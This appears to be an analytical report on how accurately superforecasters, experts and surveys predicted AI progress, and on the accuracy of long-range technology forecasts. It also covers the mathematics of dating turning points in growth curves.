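The largest comparison between superforecasters and subject experts comes from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 of them to forecast 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and to try to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress.

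| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. The experts had given each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. This evidence probably favours the experts' view of AI by odds of around 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent, when the rapid improvement of language models explains all four.

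General pessimism about technology can't explain these errors, because the same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 600,000. The actual figure was 10,000.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

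Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so this result is less embarrassing than it sounds. The no-change rule must have done very poorly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly. The success of trend extrapolation is more relevant to AI, where forecasters who expected a slowdown were usually wrong.

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The tournament therefore didn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, as people had hoped it would. Skill at short-range forecasting may be unrelated to skill at long-range forecasting. But 38 questions are also too few to rank individuals well, and noisy rankings would hide a modest link. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance,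 and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists.

### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the 2054 forecast with OpenAI's announcement 21 months after the survey, on 8 September 2026, that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This is one of the seven and concerns the equations for flowing fluids. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), the solution took 88 hours and thousands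 of AI agents working in parallel.

The researchers' date was almost exactly thirty years away, as Platt's law suggests. Researchers in earlier surveys had been even further off on a similar question. Those surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037. If the Erdős result of May 2026 meets that standard, the two forecasts were 40 and 11 years too late.

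The experts on the LEAP panel did better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Interpolating between these forecasts would put an even chance in 2037 or 2038.

Part of this lateness comes from the question's rules. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, which requires a wait of at least two years after publication and general agreement among mathematicians. Acceptance took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the seven problems that people had solved before. The Navier–Stokes solution therefore can't count before late 2028 and might not count by 2030. The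 median expert's 20% forecast will score 0.63 if it counts by then, and an excellent 0.04 if it doesn't, even though AI had solved the problem four years earlier.

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, noticed the rule and gave 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Problem. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, but a competitor solved one first. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also predicted the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

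Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and now calls that "woefully off". But if he was answering the panel's question, even 7% was too high under Clay's rules, so a forecaster can be wrong about the world and still get a good score.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic about AI was when it solved the Millennium Problems. He thinks that people who said this should now change their minds instead of choosing a harder test. They do owe an explanation, but they picked mathematics because it seemed to need general intelligence. It may need less than they thought, since a computer can check a proof and a model can practise on millions of problems. AI's success in mathematics is strong evidence that those sceptics underestimated its abilities, but weaker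 evidence about how well it can do work that is hard to check.

### Forecasts made since late 2024

People who follow AI closely have forecast it more accurately. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Half the respondents expected HLMI, machines better and cheaper than people at every task, by 2030, which made them much more bullish than the field.

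Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasters' median predictions with the results. They expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research. Their forecasts were too low for a test of hacking skills (62%, against an actual 82%) and one of ordinary computer use (60%, against 72.6%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software (88%, against 80.9%).

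This group was probably lucky as well as well-informed, since people who expect fast progress will look accurate in a year when progress is fast. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were, if anything, slightly less accurate about the benchmarks than those who expected it later. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that they mean little for real work.

The LEAP panel started about half a year later and had more information but made larger errors. Todd has been a member of the panel since August 2025 and scores its early forecasts along with his own. The table combines his figures with those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and its spring 2026 results.

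| Measure | LEAP forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
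| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | About 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The panel went wrong on time horizons by forecasting slower growth than the recent pace. When that survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year would have required doubling about every seven months, the average pace up to 2024. At the more recent pace of doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's prediction of 6 hours.

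He admits he made a similar mistake in his earlier forecasts. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the old one. That was reasonable given the uncertainty. The fast trend did continue, but that doesn't show he should have been sure it would.

His other mistake was to think about test scores in percentage points. Scores tend to follow an S-curve, so going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. On FrontierMath, the best score was 2% in late November 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. A straight line through those scores gives a forecast of 67% by the end of September 2026, while a steady rise in the log-odds gives 89%. AI reached 94% that month.

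But the method predicts well only from the right starting point. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on the same test. Starting from that score, steady growth in the log-odds would predict only 55% by September 2026. Extrapolating a trend was a better strategy than guessing, but forecasters still had to choose which trend to extrapolate.

### How fast has *AI 2027* been?

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made predictions specific enough to compare with actual progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its authors, estimated in February that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised this to about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70–90%.

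At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event it puts at the end of 2027, 33 months after it came out, would happen after 44 months, in December 2028. At 65%, the event would happen after 51 months, in mid-2029. This error is small compared with those of the surveys, whose dates were too late rather than too early.

Accuracy differed between the measures behind this average. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, which happened in October. Its revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The authors also found that AI was speeding up software research less than they had predicted. They now think this is mainly because it was helping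 less at the start than they had assumed.

*AI 2027*'s authors are grading their own work, and some of the results depend on which version of their prediction they use. Coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. *AI 2027* also described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, and their median forecasts were later.

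### Forecasts that came too soon

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States instead grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and there is still a shortage.

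The ledger's measure for this forecast is the number of jobs, but Hinton's sentence was about skill. He expected the software to improve faster than it did, and he wrongly assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once it improved. The second error is more instructive, because radiologists also do work other than reading scans, and doctors may order more scans if each one is cheaper.

The same website marks as wrong Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only forecast it marks as right is that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on against Paul Christiano. This record of one success out of five is a weak guide to how accurate company leaders usually are, because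 the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and relies partly on AI models to check its grades.

Todd thinks company leaders' forecasts have been only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when a leader says something will happen in six months, it usually takes between six and eighteen. By that rule, a forecast for the end of 2025 would mean the end of 2025 or some time in 2026, which is much closer to the truth than a date in the 2050s. However, the rule covers only forecasts a few months ahead, and nobody can yet check whether it also applies to claims about the next ten years.

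### What errors in one direction justify

Moving every date earlier by the same factor would not correct these late forecasts. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to take 29 years to solve a famous mathematical problem. It took less than two, so their estimate was about 17 times too long. They also gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042, about 17 years away. Dividing that wait by 17 gives the end of 2025, which passed without HLMI.

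The late forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the tournament, the LEAP panel and the survey about mathematics all involved people who underestimated the same few developments, such as bigger training runs and the arrival of reasoning models. If those developments continue, the forecasters will keep predicting dates that are too late, but if a shortage of computing power slows progress, those who have just moved their dates earlier could turn out to be too early.

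Something similar happened to Simon, who took his genuine early success with theorem-proving as a sign of how fast the rest of AI would advance. The comparison isn't exact, because today's forecasters can measure a trend over several years and hundreds of tasks, while Simon had a handful of programs. But the most famous forecasts that predicted advances too soon were based on a run of surprising successes.

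The record supports giving little weight to a researcher's feeling that a task is ten or thirty years away, especially if the researcher felt the same six years ago. Forecasters should also check their forecasts against the recent trend and explain any large departure from it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the assumptions in Cotra's compute-based model were mostly right but that its date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so that gap is measured against newer forecasts and can't count as another confirmed error.

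### From benchmarks to the economy

Measured in time, forecasts of AI's effects on the world have had smaller errors than forecasts of its abilities. Epoch AI reports that AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the companies had $30.4 billion. Part of the gap came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. Revenue grew 4.8-fold that year, doubling about every five months, so a nearly twofold error amounts to about five months. The LEAP panel's superforecasters were also about five months too late in their revenue forecasts, while its experts were about five years too late in their programming forecasts.

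Some forecasts about society were too high. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. The people who gave the highest numbers often expected visible job losses, which hadn't happened. But forecasters underestimated how much AI could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of that risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did.

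The forecast that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by 2026 has held up. Todd made it too, although he was more optimistic than most about AI's abilities. People who expect slow effects often cite this as evidence, but it is weak evidence because most people who expect fast effects made the same forecast.

AI is also still too small to show up clearly in economic statistics. Its annualised revenue of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. Customers may gain more from AI than they pay for it, so its true contribution could be several times its revenue and still be hard to see. If revenue triples every year, which would be slower than its recent growth, it will pass 2% of world output in 2029. The two sides expect very different growth figures from about then, and until then both can believe the same statistics support them.

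## How accurate are long-range technology forecasts in general?

Most AI forecasts whose target dates have passed looked only a few years ahead, so forecasts made ten to thirty years ahead on other subjects can help show how far to trust a forecast for 2050. Several researchers have graded collections of these longer-range forecasts and found hit rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the grading rules and the choice of forecasts.

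### Predicting nuclear powers and borders

The best-designed test of long-range forecasts comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), in which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored probabilities that 13 people gave in 1988 and 34 people gave in 1997. Each person estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 possible border changes over the same periods, such as a region breaking away from Canada or Sudan.

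The team chose subjects where change is uncommon but possible, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Nine of the 40 border changes happened.

Roughly a third of the forecasters specialised in nuclear proliferation, and about a quarter of the 1997 group specialised in border conflicts. The table compares these specialists' Brier scores, where lower is better, with those of the other forecasters and of a rule that gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the change happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the rule is hard to beat.

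| Years ahead | Nuclear: rule | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Borders: rule | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in proliferation did much better than the rule at 10 and 25 years. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%.

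Expertise made no clear difference to the accuracy of forecasts about border changes. On average, specialists gave a 37% chance to the changes that happened within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 41%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because political science has fewer reliable principles for predicting when borders will move, whereas building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering.

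Scores got worse at longer forecast horizons, and the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Part of the decline occurs because events become more common over longer periods. Always forecasting the true frequency p gives an expected score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.02 when 2% of countries change and 0.11 when 12% do.

Comparing the forecasters with the rule accounts for this. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the rule's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25, so little of their skill remained. On proliferation, specialists still had half the rule's error at 25 years.

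The study is small, and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues make a good case that the specialists did not do well just by dismissing easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil, since they stayed ahead when the comparison covered only the countries that went nuclear, or those plus other serious candidates such as Iran. But only three countries went nuclear, and Pakistan's tests followed India's, so the evidence comes from very few events.

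A single event could also have reversed a ranking. The proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. If someone had, the specialists' average score over their 10- and 25-year forecasts of nuclear war would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

### Lists of predicted inventions

Tetlock's forecasters made predictions about politics. The best-known collection of technology forecasts is a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published in 1967. They thought all 100 were very likely by 2000.

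Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight experts to rate Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. The experts used a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. By that standard, about 45% were accurate. The highest ratings went to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% accurate, while none of the other eight fields did better than 50%.

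Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. If they gave each item a 92% chance, their Brier score was about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) considers a more charitable reading, that they gave most items a 65–90% chance, but even at 65% each their score would be 0.29.

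*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) applied a stricter test to about 300 forecasts. Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy working for the US Defense Department, looked for evidence of whether and when each event had happened. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. About 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead passed, compared with 14% of longer ones.

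The consultancy later applied the same rule to 423 forecasts looking ten or more years ahead, on subjects from population to space travel. Mullins (2018) reports in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* that 36% passed. Economic forecasts did worst, with under 20% passing.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a much better result. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five publications, including a war novel, most of which dated from the 1990s. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the statements they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for entirely wrong to 1 for entirely right. The average rating was 0.76, with forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaging 0.87 and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaging 0.65.

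| Forecasts | Judges | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations by 2000 | 8 experts | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| About 300 technology forecasts | Consultancy analysts | Error of at most 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| 423 forecasts of ten years or more | Consultancy analysts | Error of at most 30% of the forecast period | 36% |
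| 81 military technologies for 2020 | 10 US Army scientists | Technology existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### Why the results differ so much

The test for the military forecasts was much easier to pass. If someone predicted in 1995 that a technology would appear in 2020, and it appeared in 2008, Kott and Perconti's judges would count the forecast as right because the technology existed by 2020. Under the 30% rule it would be wrong, because 2008 is outside the window of mid-2012 to mid-2027. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "X is possible if research goes well" became "X will be available", which could have made the forecasts look worse than they were.

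The 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. Under this rule, Mullins found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did about as well as those for exactly ten, with hit rates of 37% and 34%. Typical errors, measured in years, therefore grew roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast.

That also doesn't fit with the drop to 14% that Fye and colleagues found, even though the same consultancy used the same rule in both studies. Mullins' wider range of subjects can't explain the difference, because 37% of her technology forecasts passed. The source documents may explain it, because Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins' study for Open Philanthropy, chose reports whose writers seemed to have put serious effort into their forecasts.

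Studies of technology agree that computing was easier to predict than most other things. Albright suggested that this was because computers were already getting better and cheaper at a steady rate by 1967. In *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be* (1998), the economist John Kay argues that someone in 1966 who extended the historical pace of change would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

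This is encouraging for forecasts of computing power, but less so for forecasts of what computers will be able to do with it. A 1964 RAND study predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Computers had become far more powerful by then, and one had beaten the world chess champion, but no machine could do most of what an intelligent person can.

### What graders cannot recover

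Even the RAND forecast is hard to score, because nobody can say for certain what counts as a high-IQ machine. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser gives this kind of vagueness as one reason he learned little from old forecasts. Another forecast from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet could have made this true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

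Hindsight has more influence when a forecast is vague, because the grader has to decide what it meant while already knowing what happened. Someone who has seen armed drones may easily find one in a loose description from 1991. Hindsight can also count against forecasters. The 1964 study predicted "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, but vaccines against individual diseases were already decades old. Mullins' analysts suspected that they were misreading the forecast, and nobody can now settle what its writers meant.

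Grading precise forecasts can also go wrong. A 1978 forecast put 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 in registered employment in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so the miss was fairly small. But Mullins' method treated the forecast as a claim about when the rate would reach about 55%. That happened in 1985, just outside the allowed window, so the forecast was marked wrong.

Many other forecasts are never verified. Mullins' team could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to check, and 152 of those were correct. The hit rate for all 761 could therefore be anywhere from 20%, if every unverified forecast was wrong, to 63%, if every one was right. In the larger extension of the earlier defence study, analysts verified only 1,055 of 2,092 usable forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology*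 (2026).

Old forecasts also rarely come with probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Most studies don't show how hard the predictions were, either. A forecaster can get a high score by predicting only things that everyone expects, so a hit rate means little without a comparison, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or an extrapolation of existing trends. Kott and Perconti's 76% has no such comparison. A well-informed officer in 1995 might have done as well by assuming that every weapon then in development would eventually work.

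Mullins compares the forecasts with a random guess that would succeed 21% of the time. Her evidence doesn't support her conclusion that every forecasting method beat it. Forecasts that came from asking experts succeeded only 17% of the time, and her test checked whether each method was significantly *worse* than guessing, which a method can pass without being better than a guess. Muehlhauser is also not convinced by the random-guess comparison itself.

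It is also hard to say which methods work best. Mullins found that extending numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time, nearly three times as often as asking experts. But 60 of her 61 expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, and the trend forecasts came from three other documents, so her result is weak evidence for preferring trend models to surveys such as those of AI researchers. Fye and colleagues, who used more varied sources, found that experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods did best at predicting when.

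Both studies also report that forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early. Mullins' calculation includes only the 236 forecasts whose events happened, because an event that never happened has no date to compare. Many of the excluded forecasts may have been too optimistic, so the finding is weak evidence about whether long-range forecasters expect too much.

Forecasts that people remember are also a poor sample. In 2014, newspapers praised predictions Isaac Asimov had made about that year in 1964, but nobody seems to have measured their accuracy. People can pick examples like these to argue that forecasting works, or failures such as flying cars to argue that it doesn't. Systematic collections reduce this bias, but they still omit whatever forecasters failed to imagine. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count new technologies that nobody on their list had predicted.

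### Is long-range forecasting hopeless?

In 2015 Tetlock and a co-author wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the "excruciatingly obvious", and that experts' accuracy had declined toward chance by five years. Muehlhauser went back to the underlying data and found a modest decline, smaller than he had expected. Experts' forecasts explained only about 16% of the variation in outcomes on questions one or two years ahead, and about 13% on questions mostly three to five years ahead.

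The later results on proliferation are direct evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead. The forecasters gave probabilities, the questions had clear answers, and specialists beat a rule that used hindsight. The high scores for computing forecasts in the other collections are also evidence against that claim, but weaker.

These results don't show that long-range forecasting generally works. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, and on borders nobody beat the rule by much after 25 years. Technology forecasts have not been tested as well. The 2022 tournament compared its forecasters with simple rules, but its longer questions are still open, and individual forecasters did not beat trend extrapolation on the questions that have closed.

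Long-range forecasts do have a poor record on dates. The trend forecasts in Mullins' collection were right only about half the time, even counting misses of up to 30% of the forecast's time span as correct, and most other methods did worse. For a forecast made in 2026 about 2050, that margin would cover every year from 2043 to 2057. There is also good evidence that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, but it comes from only one book.

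Researchers have largely not measured whether technology forecasters can do better than extending a trend twenty or more years ahead. Very few forecasters stated their expectations clearly, with a probability and a baseline for comparison. AI researchers and superforecasters are now doing better at making clear forecasts and attaching probabilities, so it will at least be possible to score their forecasts for the 2040s.

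## Why are turning points so hard to date?

Technology forecasters have been better at predicting what will happen than when, and part of the reason is mathematical. Measurements made before a turning point contain very little information about its date. After the turn, a small change in growth can take decades to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation.

### Early data and the height of the ceiling

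Suppose two fields of knowledge follow S-curves. Both start by growing 10% a year, but one will level off at 100 and the other at 1,000. Today the first has reached 5, which is 5% of its ceiling.

| Date | Field with a ceiling of 100 | Field with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years ago | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 years ago | 1.90 | 1.93 |
| Today | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| In 10 years | 12.5 | 14.1 |
| In 20 years | 28 | 37 |
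| In 30 years | 51 | 96 |
| In 50 years | 89 | 439 |

Over the past 20 years the two fields have grown by 9.8% and 10.0% a year, but the first will reach its midpoint in 29 years and the second in 52. The 23-year gap is ln(1,000/100), the log of the ratio of their ceilings, divided by the growth rate of 0.1. A 5% error in measuring today's level would be enough to mistake one field for the other, and few measures of knowledge are that accurate.

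*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why better curve-fitting can't solve this problem. The ceiling barely affects the early part of an S-curve, and real curves need not have the textbook shape. If a field grows at full speed until it is halfway to its ceiling and then slows, even perfect data from the first half will fit any ceiling more than twice the current level. Early adopters of a technology may also differ from everyone else, in which case their behaviour can't be used to predict how many others will follow. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), data from the early and middle parts of an S-curve left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings, even when the starting level was known.

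People who fit S-curves to early data also tend to predict the slowdown too early. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated midpoint stayed close to the forecast date until the real midpoint arrived. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. It recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling.

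In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. His US forecast held for several decades, but world production kept rising while more and more papers predicted an imminent peak. A paper from July 2020 forecast that COVID-19 infections would peak that October and reach 14 million in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases. These failures are a good reason to distrust plateau forecasts based only on the shape of a curve. But they don't support forecasts of endless growth, because early data can't rule out a low ceiling either.

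### How long a bend takes to show

An upward bend is hard to see because growth varies from year to year. Suppose a field grows 4% in an average year, but any single year's figure is typically about 2 percentage points higher or lower. If the true rate rises to 5%, the first year's figure might easily be 3% or 7%.

Averaging over several years reduces this noise. If s is the typical yearly deviation, the average of n years has a typical error of s/√n. A common rule of thumb is to treat a change as real once it is twice its typical error. By that rule, detecting a change of d points in the growth rate takes n = (2s/d)² years. With 2-point noise, a 1-point rise takes 4² = 16 years to detect. A 10-point rise gives n = 0.16, so it is detectable within the first year.

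| Rise in the growth rate | Noise of 2 points | Noise of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64 years | 400 years |
| 1 point | 16 years | 100 years |
| 2 points | 4 years | 25 years |
| 5 points | First year | 4 years |
| 10 points | First year | First year |

These waits are too short for most real cases. After 16 years, noise still keeps the 1-point rise from passing the test about half the time. A 90% chance of passing takes about 43 years. The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the old growth rate exactly. If that rate comes from 50 years of equally noisy data, the wait grows from 16 years to about 24. With only 16 years of earlier data, no wait would be long enough to confirm the bend by this rule.

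A large change is therefore much easier to detect than a small one. If AI raised a field's growth from 2% to 20% a year, as a tenfold speed-up would require, anyone could see it almost at once in a measure that responded without delay. But if AI has already raised the rate of scientific progress by half a percentage point, people could still be disputing it decades from now.

### How errors grow with distance

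Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly trend forecasts go wrong. They took the historical costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and forecast later costs from each past date by continuing the average change of the previous five years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

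Their model treats cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year the cost falls by some average percentage, plus or minus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. The expected squared error for a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, is proportional to τ + τ²/m. The τ term comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the trend.

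With five yearly changes to learn from, the typical error is 5 times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead, and 9 times as large at twenty years. If the forecaster knew the trend exactly, those figures would be about 3 and 4.5. Roughly half of a 20-year error therefore comes from not knowing how fast the technology was really improving. (These errors are in the logarithm of cost, so in money terms they grow faster.)

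Real errors grew in about this way, although the model matched their full size only when shocks persisted a little from one year to the next. Forecasts became more accurate as Farmer and Lafond used longer records, up to the 16 years they could test. If growth rates often changed, older data should have made the forecasts worse. They conclude that breaks in trend do happen, but are not so large or common that they make forecasting impossible. They may be slightly too optimistic, since they first removed 13 technologies that hadn't clearly improved over the whole record, including nuclear power and crude oil, and a forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to leave out. At the longest horizons, progress was also slightly slower than the forecasts.

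Technologies that improve quickly are harder to forecast. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by an average of 57% a year over the 13 years of data, but the yearly shocks were about as large as the trend. By the formula above, it would take about 16 years to confirm that sequencing's rate of improvement had halved, and 36 years for solar panels, whose cost fell by about 10% a year with shocks of about 15%.

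Solar power is also the best-known trend that experts expected to flatten. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency's yearly outlooks projected that installations would level off, but they kept rising. Farmer and Lafond point out that even in the agency's optimistic "high renewable" scenario, solar panels would not produce 16% of the world's electricity until 2050. Panels produced about 7% in 2024, double their share three years earlier. If their share keeps doubling every three years, it will reach 16% around 2028.

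But the trend forecast that Farmer and Lafond compared with this scenario will also fail. They extrapolated past growth and found that solar could supply 20% of all the energy people use by 2027. Electricity makes up only about a fifth of energy use, so solar would have to provide nearly all electricity. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from its past trend. Experts have also been too optimistic. For several decades, American nuclear power cost about three times what experts had forecast.

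### What the long curves predict

Forecasters trying to predict when the next turning point will come often look at much longer records, hoping that past turning points follow a pattern.

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases of scientific publications reaching back to the seventeenth century. Across the whole period, the stock of publications grew by 4.1% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. Simple exponential growth fitted the total better than a single S-curve, the shape that the historian Derek de Solla Price had argued in the 1960s science must follow because people and money are limited. Several periods of exponential growth, each with its own rate, fitted far better than either, and the team links the changes in rate to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War.

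Even in hindsight, with three and a half centuries of data, it isn't clear how many times the growth rate changed. Models with four and five growth periods scored almost the same, −549.85 and −549.89, on a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra periods (lower is better). An earlier study by Bornmann and Mutz (2014), also called *Growth rates of modern science*, counted cited references as well as publications and found three periods, with the growth rate tripling from each period to the next.

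The newer study also counts every paper ever published, which makes changes in the growth rate harder to see. If yearly output had been growing at 4% and suddenly began to grow at 8%, the growth rate of the total would take about 14 years to reach 6%, halfway to its new level. This record supports a forecast that the pace of science will change again, but it doesn't show when.

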